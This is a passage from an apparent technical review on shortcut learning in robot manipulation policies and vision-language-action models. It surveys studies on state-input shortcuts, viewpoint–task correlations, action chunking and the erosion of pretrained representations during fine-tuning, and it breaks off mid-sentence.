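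*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* compared error on held-out demonstrations with success on a real robot, using 930 attempts by a low-cost arm to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Diffusion policies had the lowest error of any policy type but succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of their attempts, the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure, because the person controlling the arm always moved it eventually.

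The recordings began with a short idle period, when the right prediction at nearly every time step is to stay still and nothing in the image shows when to start moving. Cutting the idle period raised success from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70. Two models with averaged weights, trained on the uncut recordings, also started more often than their counterparts without averaging (12 of 20 attempts against 2 of 20), so the idle frames may not be the whole explanation.

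The validation error was more informative once the arm moved. SmolVLA and π0.5 had almost equal errors, and they succeeded in 71% and 73% of the attempts in which they started. But π0.5 always started and SmolVLA often didn't, so SmolVLA's overall success rate was only 38%. The validation error didn't reflect this difference in how often the two models started.

### The robot's state as a shortcut

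In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested when relying on the robot's state does harm. They ran an image-only policy on a simulated assembly task and, for ten time steps, replaced its actions with those of a policy that also received the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The swap made little difference while the arm kept moving steadily, but it noticeably reduced success when the arm had to locate its next target, which depends on vision.

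Learning from the state lowers the loss faster than learning from images, and Lu and colleagues argue that this leaves little training signal for vision, as in gradient starvation. To test this, they shrank the updates to the state branch around changes of movement. The loss fell more slowly at first but ended lower. The ordinary policy had therefore not reached the best fit its data and loss allowed, which suggests that the optimiser was responsible. In a bin-picking task with objects outside their usual positions, the success rate was 59% with images alone, 32% with images and state, and 67% with images, state and the adjusted updates.

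In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) removed the state input altogether. They fine-tuned π0 on tasks such as putting a pen in a holder, for which they used 300 demonstrations, all at a table height of 80 cm. The policy with state input succeeded in all 30 trials at that height and in none at 72 or 90 cm. When they corrected the state reading by the change in table height, it succeeded in all 30 trials at both new heights. The camera images and weights were the same, which is strong evidence that the policy could handle the new scenes but had failed because it was relying on the height reading.

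Across the real-world tasks, removing the state input raised average success from 0% to 85% when the height changed and from 6% to 64% when objects or the robot's arms moved horizontally. Success under the training conditions barely changed. These figures depend on two conditions:

- **Relative actions.** The policy predicted how far to move the gripper from its present position. With absolute gripper positions, or with joint angles of either kind, success at new heights and horizontal positions was 0% even without state input. The same gripper movement requires different joint movements at different heights, and a policy that can't sense its joints can't work those out from the same view.
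- **A full view of the task.** In the main pick-and-place tests, two wide-angle cameras on the wrist showed the area above and below the gripper. With only an overhead camera, the pen task fell to 22% at new heights and 13% at new horizontal positions. Shirt folding and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator used ordinary wrist cameras, and removing the state still raised success from 18% to 83% and from 12% to 78%.

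The immediate loss is only part of the explanation here. The table never changed height in training, so the gripper's height and the visible scene were redundant cues, like the viewpoint and the instruction in tasks C and D. Varying the table height from 75 to 84 cm in training was not enough to fix this, as the policy with state input had a success rate of only 12% at 72 and 90 cm.

Removing the state also has drawbacks. Lu and colleagues found that the state helps with tasks that need precision, such as threading, and tasks in which something blocks the camera's view of the target. In the threading task, policies using only images succeeded in 44% of trials. Adding the state in the ordinary way reduced this to 33%, but adding it with the adjusted updates, which kept it from displacing vision during training, raised success to 53%.

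The starting pose can be the same kind of shortcut. In *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, Jung and Park (2026) fine-tuned GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia, to make a simulated humanoid pick up an apple. In the first dataset, the robot started in one pose when the apple was on the left and another when it was on the right. Either pose could occur when the apple was in the centre. The policy tended to choose which hand to use based on the starting pose. A new dataset of about the same size paired each of eight starting poses with apples on both sides. With this dataset, average success across six test poses rose from 5.8% to 63.3% with a head camera alone, and from 14.2% to 72.5% with wrist cameras added.

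At one pose that the new dataset didn't include, the robot still reached with its right hand in seven of eight trials when the apple was on its left. Copying the angles of two right-arm joints from another pose reduced this to none of four trials. Making the reverse change at the other pose raised it from none of 12 to seven of seven. Swapping two different joints had no effect, but their angles were similar in both poses, so this control changed the pose much less. The experiment shows that the arm's pose determined the choice of hand. Moving the arm also changed the camera images, so the policy could have gotten the pose from either the images or the joint angles. The experiment covers one task and one robot, with few trials per condition.

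### When earlier correct steps give the answer away

Language models have a closely related problem, which Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) isolated with a puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. These models usually learn by teacher forcing, in which the input for each prediction includes all the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have produced different ones.

The puzzle uses a path-star graph, in which $d$ separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the central node and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the nodes from the centre to the goal. The puzzle is easy to solve backwards, because each node on the way from the goal to the centre has only one predecessor.

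During training, predicting the third node on the path doesn't require the goal, because the model has the correct second node in its input and only one connection leads outwards from there. The same is true of almost every later node. Predicting the second node does require the goal, because $d$ connections lead outwards from the centre and only the goal determines which is right.

A graph might have five paths, each with four nodes after the centre, and 100 possible labels. Guessing labels at random gives a loss of $4\ln100\approx18.4$ nats for the whole path. A model that guesses the first node from the five candidates and looks up the rest has a loss of $\ln5\approx1.6$ nats, which is 91% lower, without using the goal.

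Learning to predict the first node is hard because the model has to trace the whole path back from the goal, and one wrong step gives the wrong answer. The model could have learned the individual steps from the later nodes, but the lookup rule already predicts those nodes, so they no longer provide any error to learn from.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about $1/d$ of the time, as if choosing at random. When they were given a random first node, most models followed the path from that node to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Training the models to write the path backwards largely solved the puzzle. Hiding the correct earlier nodes during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, where the models learned the later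 nodes first.

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) got the same result in *Looking beyond the next token* by changing only the training data. Ordinary training gave 50%, 20% and 5% accuracy with 2, 5 and 20 paths. Inserting part of the later path before the first node in some training examples raised all three to 100%, even when the model wrote its answer in the usual order. With two longer paths, accuracy stayed at about 50% unless the model itself first wrote part of the later path, which raised accuracy to 91%.

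Behaviour cloning gives a policy the same kind of help, because every image in a demonstration shows the result of the operator's earlier correct choices. The policy needs the instruction for an early decision, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that π0.5 usually ignored a new instruction to fetch a different object once the arm was moving toward the first one.

However, the robot's decision may be much easier than the path-star model's. A pretrained backbone can often locate a named object without a long search, and Lian and colleagues' policy chose correctly among the ten tasks of LIBERO Goal after ordinary training. Unlike most shortcuts, the one in the path-star task also fails on new examples of the same kind as the training data, so testing whole paths reveals the failure immediately.

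### What action chunks change

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) introduced ACT, a policy that predicts and executes a chunk of $k$ actions before taking a new observation. This reduces the number of decisions by a factor of $k$, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate. The paper also suggests that chunks help with pauses in demonstrations, since a single-step policy can't infer the length of a pause from the current scene.

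Predicting actions in chunks makes it harder to get a low loss by repeating the last action. On the sine wave, repetition explains 99.6% of the variance for a single action and about 90% for a chunk of eight. For a chunk of 50, it does worse than always predicting the average. In a recording of 1,000 steps with one switch from braking to accelerating, repetition gets 0.1% of single actions wrong but about 2.5% of the actions in chunks of 50. The policy can learn something useful from the larger error only if the earlier image shows a sign of the coming change, and a red light doesn't show when it will turn green.

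The ball-picking study partly fits this. ACT executed 100 actions at a time and always started, while the diffusion policy executed 24 and rarely did. But π0.5 and SmolVLA both executed 50, and only SmolVLA had trouble starting, so chunk length can't be the only factor.

A model that produces a chunk of actions token by token can copy earlier tokens in the same chunk. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to draw a smooth curve through four given points, using the same 256 bins as OpenVLA. The curve kept the same shape but was sampled at between 25 and 800 steps. The error rose steeply with the sampling rate, until the model just repeated its first value. A sine wave sampled 800 times per cycle moves by at most about one bin per step, so a model that copies the previous token has almost nothing left to learn. *FAST* instead compresses the chunk into a few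 numbers that describe its overall shape, which kept the error low at every sampling rate.

Predicting actions in chunks doesn't remove the other cues, because a policy can continue a memorised movement for 50 steps as well as for one. Zhao and colleagues tested π0, ACT and a diffusion policy, all of which predict chunks, and none of them succeeded at a new table height when given state input.

Chunking improves success rates, but apparently not because predicting several actions teaches a network better internal features. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* and found that it did not account for the benefit. On 90 LIBERO tasks, a policy that produced one action at a time from a slightly old observation did as well as one that executed chunks. People react with a delay, and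 their actions were easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier. Where a fixed delay was not enough, the rest of the benefit came from learning to act at many different delays, which works like averaging several models. A higher success rate with chunks is therefore weak evidence that the policy has learned to use the instruction or the identity of objects.

With long chunks, though, the robot can't correct a mistake until it looks again, as *Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) points out. The student's household robot still did about three times better when it executed 50 actions before replanning than when it replanned at every step and averaged the results. Even then, the loss covered only about two seconds of movement at a time, and only training on task outcomes would score the whole attempt. This robot sometimes carried a box to the garage and left without putting it down,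 and it could have done so while predicting nearly every chunk correctly.

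## What does the account predict for narrow robot datasets, and does it hold?

Most of the theory so far comes from classifiers and small models, but it makes definite predictions about a robot policy fine-tuned on a few tasks, each recorded under its own conditions. Researchers have now tested several of these predictions on VLAs.

### Predictions for a policy trained on two tasks

If the viewpoint always matches the instruction, as with tasks C and D, a policy that follows the viewpoint instead of the instruction fits every recording. It should pass ordinary tests and fail crossed ones by competently carrying out the wrong task. The linear model with two redundant cues failed similarly, giving wrong answers in crossed cases almost as confidently as right ones in ordinary cases.

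More recordings of the same kind should not help, because if the two cues always indicate the same action, the recordings contain no information about which one to follow.

Recordings in which the cues disagree should help, and should help faster the more common they are. In the two-weight model trained on squared error, the correct rule took over at time 3.2 when 5% of the examples were exceptions. With 1% exceptions, the slow learning rate is 0.036 and the correct rule takes over at about time 16. A few such recordings could therefore be enough in principle, but could have little effect if an engineer mixes them into a large dataset and stops training at the usual point.

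When several cues predict the task equally well, the policy should rely most on the one that differs most between tasks, because gradient descent makes the output depend most on that cue. This prediction depends on the optimiser, unlike the one about more recordings.

### Clusters in Open X-Embodiment

Xing and colleagues asked whether the data used to pretrain VLAs has this structure. They took 27 sub-datasets from Open X-Embodiment, ran the first image of each episode through two pretrained image networks, and compared the resulting feature vectors $x$. Their measures of diversity within a sub-dataset $D_i$, and of disparity between $m$ sub-datasets, are

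$$S_{\text{diversity}}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x,x'\sim D_i}\left[e^{-t\|x-x'\|^2}\right]},\qquad S_{\text{disparity}}=\frac{m(m-1)}{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i,\,x'\sim D_j}\left[e^{-t\|x-x'\|^2}\right]}.$$

The exponential measures how similar two images are. It equals 1 when they are identical, and with $t=20$ it falls to 0.82 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.007 at a distance of 0.5. A sub-dataset whose images are all identical has a diversity of 1. Disparity is high when almost no image in one sub-dataset has a near match in another.

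The robot sub-datasets were far less diverse than common collections of photographs. Even DROID, which was designed to have varied scenes, was several orders of magnitude less diverse. When Xing and colleagues projected the features onto a plane, the sub-datasets formed separate clusters, while the photograph collections overlapped. Such projections can exaggerate gaps, but the disparity measure also shows a separation. Disparity was higher for the robot data than for the photographs at a large $t$, which counts only close matches, but lower at a small $t$, because most of the robot scenes are indoor tabletops. So the scenes are broadly alike, but one laboratory's images almost never closely match another's. The tasks hardly overlap either, with only 165 of 182,158 task instructions occurring in more than one sub-dataset.

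Clustering does not always create a shortcut. In the Language Table sub-dataset, the lighting changed occasionally, but the robot performed the same mix of tasks under each kind of light, so a policy could not infer the task from the lighting. A policy could infer the task from the surroundings in a sub-dataset from Berkeley, where people moving in the background caused changes that coincided with changes of task, and in one from Carnegie Mellon, where the scene and the task changed together.

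Three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment did behave as if they were using such a cue. When told in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge recordings, all three went to pick up a Coke can, which only the RT-1 recordings include. The policies performed the wrong task competently, but Xing and colleagues did not establish which part of the scene triggered this behavior. They list this as a limitation. Their analysis shows that large mixed datasets contain clusters, but not which shortcuts policies learn from them.

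### How much the viewpoint reveals

To connect this structure to shortcuts, Xing and colleagues considered a dataset made of two equally large sub-datasets. Let $u$ be something that matters for the task, such as the object's position, and $v$ something that does not, such as the viewpoint. The sub-datasets share no values of $u$ or $v$, and within each one the two vary independently. Knowing $v$ then reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from, but nothing further about $u$. That is worth exactly one bit, so $I(u,v)=1$. Each factor's total entropy is that bit plus the average entropy within the sub-datasets:

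$$H(u)=1+\tfrac12\big[H(u_1)+H(u_2)\big],\qquad H(v)=1+\tfrac12\big[H(v_1)+H(v_2)\big].$$

Dividing the shared information by the average of the two entropies gives the normalised mutual information,

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4},\qquad C=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2).$$

| Contents of each sub-dataset, all equally likely | $C$ | Normalised mutual information | Uncertainty about position, given viewpoint |
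|---|---|---|---|
| One position, one viewpoint | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| One position, four viewpoints | 4 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Four positions, one viewpoint | 4 | 0.5 | 2 bits |
| Four positions, four viewpoints | 8 | 0.33 | 2 bits |

Xing and colleagues conclude that diversity weakens the spurious correlation, but the shared information is one bit in every row, and the ratio falls only because the denominator grows. The last column is more useful because it corresponds to the upper limit on what the instruction can add. With one position and four viewpoints, the viewpoint still identifies the position every time, so the policy can ignore everything else without losing accuracy. With four positions for each viewpoint, a policy that relies on the viewpoint alone will often reach for the wrong place. Adding viewpoints without adding positions leaves the shortcut just as accurate, so if it helps,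 it must do so by making the shortcut harder to learn.

A further theorem gives an upper bound on the correlation when sub-datasets overlap. The bound falls as they share more values and reaches zero when they share all of them. It fails if the shared values are more common in one sub-dataset than in the other. Suppose one laboratory performs task C in 90% of its recordings and, independently, uses viewpoint A in 90%, while another favours task D and viewpoint B just as strongly. Both laboratories record both tasks from both viewpoints, so the bound is zero. Yet in the combined data, 82% of the recordings from viewpoint A show task C, and the normalised mutual information is 0.32. To remove the correlation, the laboratories would have to use the shared conditions about equally often.

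### Three policies in simulation

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas with LIBERO tasks in which the arm puts a bowl on a plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts. One sub-dataset paired one set of starting positions with one range of camera angles, and the other paired a different set with a different range. The crossed tests paired each set of positions with the other set's camera range.

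The researchers had removed a second bowl that these scenes normally contain, so a policy could have succeeded without the instruction by locating the only bowl in view. A policy that followed the viewpoint therefore used neither the instruction nor the bowl's visible position.

They trained three policies: a diffusion policy that receives no instruction, MiniVLA (a VLA with under a billion parameters), and π0, fine-tuned from its pretrained weights. When each sub-dataset covered a narrow range of angles and the ranges were far apart, all three relied entirely on the viewpoint and never succeeded in a crossed test. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this reliance, and crossed success rose above zero. Reliance on the viewpoint faded before success began to rise, so a policy can stop relying on the shortcut and still be unable to do the task.

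The viewpoint still identifies a recording's sub-dataset as long as the two ranges don't overlap, however wide they are. The improvement therefore suggests that the shortcut became harder to learn, as the theory of availability would predict. But widening the ranges around fixed centres also brings their edges closer together, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of diversity from that of disparity.

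Adding more bowl positions to each sub-dataset also helped the two VLAs, but not the diffusion policy. Xing and colleagues attribute this to its lack of language input.

For each policy, the researchers looked for the range of camera settings where its behaviour changed and ran the experiments there. The results show that such a transition exists. They don't show how often an ordinary laboratory dataset would fall on the wrong side of it, or which policy is the most robust.

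### Ten viewpoints for ten tasks

Varying the camera can also make a policy worse. In another experiment, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, and MiniVLA's crossed success fell to zero.

With five tasks at each of two viewpoints, knowing the viewpoint leaves $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ bits of uncertainty about the task, but if each task has its own viewpoint, it leaves none. The correlation then rises from 0.46 to 1. Counting the extra viewpoints as diversity in the formula would give 0.30, but the formula doesn't apply here because it requires the task and the viewpoint to be independent within each sub-dataset. A laboratory could easily cause this problem by moving the camera whenever it starts recording a new task.

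*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) recommends collecting data in as many environments as possible, with a single, unique object in each. This seems to conflict with the finding above, but each policy in that study learned only one task. The policy could not use the environment to infer which task to perform, so pairing each environment with one object did no harm. The same advice would be risky for a policy that has to choose between tasks.

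### A third object filmed from both cameras

The test on a real robot used π0 and two objects, a bag of tissues and a bag of snacks. Both were on the table in every recording. One camera filmed the 20 demonstrations with the tissues, and a second camera in a different place filmed the 20 with the snacks.

People watched videos of the crossed trials and scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly followed the shortcut, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if it hesitated or reached for a point between the objects. The shortcut degree is the average of these scores.

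| Training data | Shortcut degree | Crossed success |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus synthetic images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

With ten trials in each crossed condition, 0.2 corresponds to 4 successes in 20 and 0.75 to 15 in 20. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 0.75 and 0.55 could be. The experiment had no control that added an equal number of recordings of the original pairs, so it does not completely rule out a benefit from having more data.

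Xing and colleagues call the recordings of the third object a bridge between the two sub-datasets. If all four groups of recordings were the same size, the normalised mutual information would fall from 1 to 0.4, and the instruction would carry one bit of information that the viewpoint doesn't. But none of the new recordings showed the tissues from the second camera or the snacks from the first, so a policy could still have fitted all the data with the rule "fetch the third object when told to, and otherwise choose the object by the camera".

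π0 did not learn this rule. The data were still ambiguous about which rule was intended for the first two objects, but once π0 needed the instruction for some of the recordings, it used the instruction for the others too. This resembles Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, in which a shared pathway learned faster when more tasks used it. It suggests that gradient descent can favour the intended rule when that rule is useful often enough in the data.

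The synthetic images came from a network that redraws a scene from a new angle. These images supplied the missing combinations, so the viewpoint rule no longer fitted the data. Object augmentation works similarly. In another pair of tasks, the robot had to fetch a banana or a watermelon, and the camera, tablecloth and object always changed together. Xing and colleagues cut the objects out of the images, filled in the background, and pasted each object into the other's scene. This lowered the shortcut degree on the real robot from 0.8 to about 0.25. In simulation, they measured only the shortcut degree, not task success, because the pasted images were crude. They did not try any of these methods on a dataset the size of Open X-Embodiment.

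### Crossed tests by other groups

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated the viewpoint experiment in LIBERO and replaced human scoring with a fixed criterion. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong bowl when it first closed. When the two viewpoints were far apart, π0 succeeded in 70% of ordinary trials and in none of the crossed trials, where it followed the viewpoint 99% of the time. They found the same pattern in a different simulator with background colour as the cue. One model, SmolVLA, did not follow the cue in either simulator, so the outcome depends on more than the data.

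These datasets were built to contain a shortcut, while LIBERO has natural ones. The experiments that hid the instruction could not show whether normally trained policies use LIBERO's shortcuts. Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested this in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* by giving a fine-tuned OpenVLA the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. In the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share a scene, the policy performed the instructed task in 97% of episodes. In the Object suite, where the layout identifies the task, it performed the instructed task in at most 1% of episodes and the layout's usual task in at least 97%. A single policy trained on several suites at once behaved the same way. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a similar contrast, with the policy needing the instruction for all of its success on Goal and for 2% of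 its success on Object.

π0.5 was less clear-cut. On the Object suite, it followed the new instruction in 28% of episodes and the layout in 30%, and completed neither task in the remaining 42%. The instruction still had some influence, but not enough for the policy to act on it reliably.

The instruction itself can also be a shortcut. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions or scenes in LIBERO and labelled 381 of π0.5's attempts by what the arm did. The arm performed a familiar task or a mixture of familiar ones in 69% of attempts, and its movement became incoherent in only 4%. When they swapped two objects but kept the instruction, the arm often went to where the named object used to be and picked up whatever was there. If each instruction always appears with the same layout in training, a policy can use the instruction to recall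 a memorised movement. This fits the training recordings as well as ignoring the instruction does, and neither requires the policy to identify the named object.

Other tests show brittleness without identifying a shortcut. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, placed three to five irrelevant objects on the table, and π0.5's success rate at stacking blocks fell from 94% to 61%. They attribute the drop to training that supervises only the actions. They may be right, but clutter could also confuse a policy that was looking for the correct object.

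### Which cue wins

A second experiment by Gerigk and colleagues tests the effect of a cue's size. A real robot had to place a cup on the left or the right. In one dataset, the cup's colour always indicated the side. Another dataset also had a blue towel in the background of every left-side recording. The towel added no information, since the cup's colour already identified the task, but it made the difference between the two tasks much easier to see.

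In crossed tests, SmolVLA followed the cue in 0% of trials with the cup alone and 27.5% with the towel. For a variant built on an older version of the same backbone, the rate rose from 17.5% to 100%. Both policies succeeded in at least 95% of ordinary trials throughout. The researchers trained only one copy of each policy per dataset, but the effect is large and in the predicted direction.

Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, compared cues that are all part of the instruction. They fine-tuned six policies on data in which two attributes always went together, such as every cup being red and every star being blue. Then they asked for a blue cup when the table held only a blue star and a red cup. If $N_1$ is the number of trials in which the robot went by the first attribute, and $N_2$ the number in which it went by the second, the dominance of the first is

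$$\frac{N_1-N_2}{N_1+N_2}.$$

Colour dominated object type, size and location in all six policies. π0.5 favoured colour over object type by 57 points, which means that it followed colour in about 79% of the trials that went one way or the other. Size lost most of its comparisons. Verbs rank just above size overall, but the ranking counts wins and ignores margins, and five of the six policies favoured colour over the verb by less than seven points. Qi and colleagues suggest that colour wins because vision networks extract it so easily. This fits the prediction, but they did not measure how strongly the networks represented each attribute.

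One result goes against the simplest version of the account, which predicts that a policy will ignore language if the image alone identifies the task. Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned OpenVLA on the Goal suite after painting a small square in the corner of every training image, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. When the instruction conflicted with the square, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a control trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy performed the task that matched the square only 7 to 8% of the time.

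Lian and colleagues' claim that a fully predictive image prevents a policy from learning to use language is therefore too strong. Xie and Alanwar argue that OpenVLA's pretraining had given the instruction a head start, so the policy fitted the data through language before it had learned anything from the square. This is gradient starvation with the roles reversed. The square's small size could also explain the result, and a test with the whole background in the task's colour would help to separate the two explanations.

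### More recordings or different ones

Chen and colleagues tested whether more of the same data helps by training on between 25% and 100% of the original LIBERO demonstrations for the same number of steps. When they swapped objects or changed the requested task, the success rate was always at least 34 percentage points lower than under familiar conditions.

On a real arm, they kept the number of demonstrations at 400 and changed only the layouts. A policy trained on a single layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. One trained on four layouts, in which the same instruction required different reaches, succeeded in 30 of 40. With objects in familiar positions, the single-layout policy succeeded in 40 of 40 trials and the four-layout policy in 37. Because both policies had the same number of demonstrations, this is better evidence than the third-object experiment that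 the kind of data matters rather than the amount.

The new data helped only with what it varied. In simulation, Chen and colleagues created extra demonstrations by mirroring or shifting scenes, and π0.5's average success rate with swapped objects rose from 36% to about 56%. But every instruction in the Spatial suite still mentioned the bowl, and when a new instruction named a different object, the arm kept picking up the bowl.

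Their first attempt also failed badly in the Object suite, where ordinary success fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring the scenes front to back changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, so the new recordings contradicted the old rule without giving the policy a clear visual cue for the right one.

*CAST* (2025) takes the opposite approach and pairs the same observation with several instructions and matching actions. In manipulation tasks with distracting objects, this doubled the success rate.

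Collecting every combination of scene and task is expensive, so it matters which ones a laboratory chooses. Qi and colleagues propose a method that devotes more of the data collection to attributes that policies tend to neglect, and links the values of each attribute through shared combinations. They tested it on three real-robot tasks, each with 16 possible instructions and 100 demonstrations. With their method, the policy succeeded in 88 of 144 trials, compared with 65 when they chose combinations at random and 46 when they varied one attribute at a time. In the one task where they tried it, spreading the 100 demonstrations over all 16 combinations did worse than their method, probably because each combination then had too few demonstrations. But in one simulated comparison involving verbs and sizes, random selection did better than their method, 68% to 51%.

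All such methods rely on the policy's ability to recombine what it has learned. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (2026) found that this worked for shadow direction but not for the position and direction of a light source, and advises checking that recombination works for each factor before relying on it.

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) report the least encouraging results. They wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes, so that only the instruction distinguished a new task from an original one. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. It failed in all 260 trials where the instruction named a new destination.

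They then trained it on five of the new tasks and one original task, and success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%. When they added the other original tasks, it reached only 4%. The new demonstrations fell from about five-sixths of the total to about one-eighth, while the number of training steps stayed the same. The two-weight model predicts this drop in success when the recordings that break a correlation become rarer, though each new task also received far fewer updates.

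Dilution cannot be the whole explanation. In another run, Hou and Zhao trained only on 16 new tasks, with no original data to dilute them, and success on those tasks was 6.2%, compared with 26.2% for the model they started from. Training on only one new task had reached 90%. A shortcut that fits the training data would not cause a policy to fail to learn most of the tasks in that data.

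## Is the higher-level representation erased, unused or overridden?

When a policy reaches for the wrong object, its higher-level representation may be erased, unused or overridden. Training may have erased the features that link the instruction to an object in the image. The features may have survived without affecting the action. Or they may pull the arm towards the right object while something else pulls it more strongly towards another. The arm makes the same mistake in each case, but the remedies differ, because the policy needs more training if it has lost the link but may not otherwise.

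Researchers have three main tools for telling these cases apart. A probe is a small classifier that they train on a network's frozen internal features to test whether those features contain certain information. An attention map shows how strongly one part of the input, such as the word "bottle", draws on each patch of the image. In an intervention, researchers change something inside the network, for example by cutting a connection, and check whether the arm behaves differently.

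| State of the link between name and object | Probe for the named object's location | Effect of cutting the link | Effect of cutting a competing pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Fails | No change in correct reaches | No change in correct reaches |
| Unused | Succeeds | No change in correct reaches | No change in correct reaches |
| Overridden | Succeeds | Fewer correct reaches | More correct reaches |

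A probe can help distinguish an erased link from one that survives, but only an intervention can distinguish an unused link from an overridden one.

### What retraining the last layer recovers

In image classification, neglected features can often be recovered. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The paper argues that ordinary training teaches the intended features well enough, and the method raises accuracy on images where the shortcut fails. In those cases, the network had already learned the features, but its last layer gave them too little weight.

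Retraining the last layer does not always bring complete recovery. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that the retrained models could still depend on spurious cues.

Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, tested a shortcut that held for every training image. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and the label depended only on the photograph. Cars and cats always appeared with the digit 1, and trucks and dogs with a different digit. The network used the digit to narrow the options to two, then only had to tell a vehicle from an animal. When test images paired the digit 1 with a dog, the network labeled them "cat" 99% of the time.

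Across all combinations of digit and photograph, the network's accuracy was 49%. Retraining the last layer raised this to 68%, about halfway to the 88% reached by a network trained on the photographs alone. Du suggests that the intermediate layers may have lost the missing information. They may also never have learned it, since the network could classify the training examples by the digit alone, without distinguishing cats from dogs.

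A narrow robot dataset can resemble this case, because its shortcut may have no exceptions either. But a VLA's backbone could already recognise objects before robot training. If it can't afterwards, the training must have removed or disrupted that ability.

### Signs of erosion

In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the VLM it was fine-tuned from. They showed both models photographs of cups, bottles and knives, asked whether the object was there, and plotted each model's internal features for the object's name. Prismatic's features formed a separate cluster for each object, while OpenVLA's overlapped. OpenVLA's attention was also scattered across the background in scenes where another VLM's attention focused on the named object.

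Plots of this kind can merge clusters that are separate in the full feature space. Kachaev and colleagues found less damage when they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to sort photographs into 100 categories using OpenVLA's frozen visual features. Its accuracy was 79.88% with the released model and 77.48% after ordinary fine-tuning on 1,400 simulated demonstrations. This fine-tuning therefore removed little of the category information, although the released model had already undergone lengthy robot training.

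Kachaev and colleagues also tested general knowledge by instructing OpenVLA to put a carrot on one of several boards, such as the one showing a yield sign. They gave Prismatic the same scenes and asked it where the board was. Prismatic scored 62% on both weather symbols and public information signs, while OpenVLA scored 32% and 24%. Both models scored 69% on colours. They suggest that OpenVLA lost concepts that are rare in robot data and kept colour because it is useful for control.

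But Prismatic answered in words, while OpenVLA had to move an arm. OpenVLA would have the same low score if it still recognised a yield sign but had never learned to use that information to choose a movement. The test shows that the knowledge doesn't affect the action, which is compatible with both erased and unused features.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), found that much of the original vocabulary survives. It examined the feed-forward layers, each of which adds up fixed vectors $w_i$ in proportions that depend on the input $x$:

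$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i.$$

Each vector raises the scores of particular output tokens, so the researchers could list the words it made more likely. Vectors with a recognisable theme were about as common in π0 as in the VLM it was built on. The researchers then compared π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that predicts action tokens, before and after fine-tuning on DROID. Almost all of the most significant changes involved action tokens. Common words from the DROID instructions appeared 1.2 times as often as before.

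Some of these vectors also affect how the robot moves. When Häon and colleagues activated OpenVLA's vectors for words like "fast", the gripper moved 28% further on average than when they activated the ones for "slow". Still, a surviving vector for "bottle" doesn't show that the network can find the bottle in a picture. DROID is also much more varied than the data a single laboratory usually collects.

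In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record of erosion during narrow fine-tuning. They fine-tuned π0 on LIBERO for 30,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000. For each copy and the starting model, they averaged the features at the action positions in layer 10 of 18, then tested how well these features matched the instruction, as represented by a separate pretrained model.

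Two small networks projected the action features and the instruction into a common space, giving $\hat z_a$ and $\hat z_t$. With $B$ examples in a batch, the networks learned to bring matching pairs together by minimising

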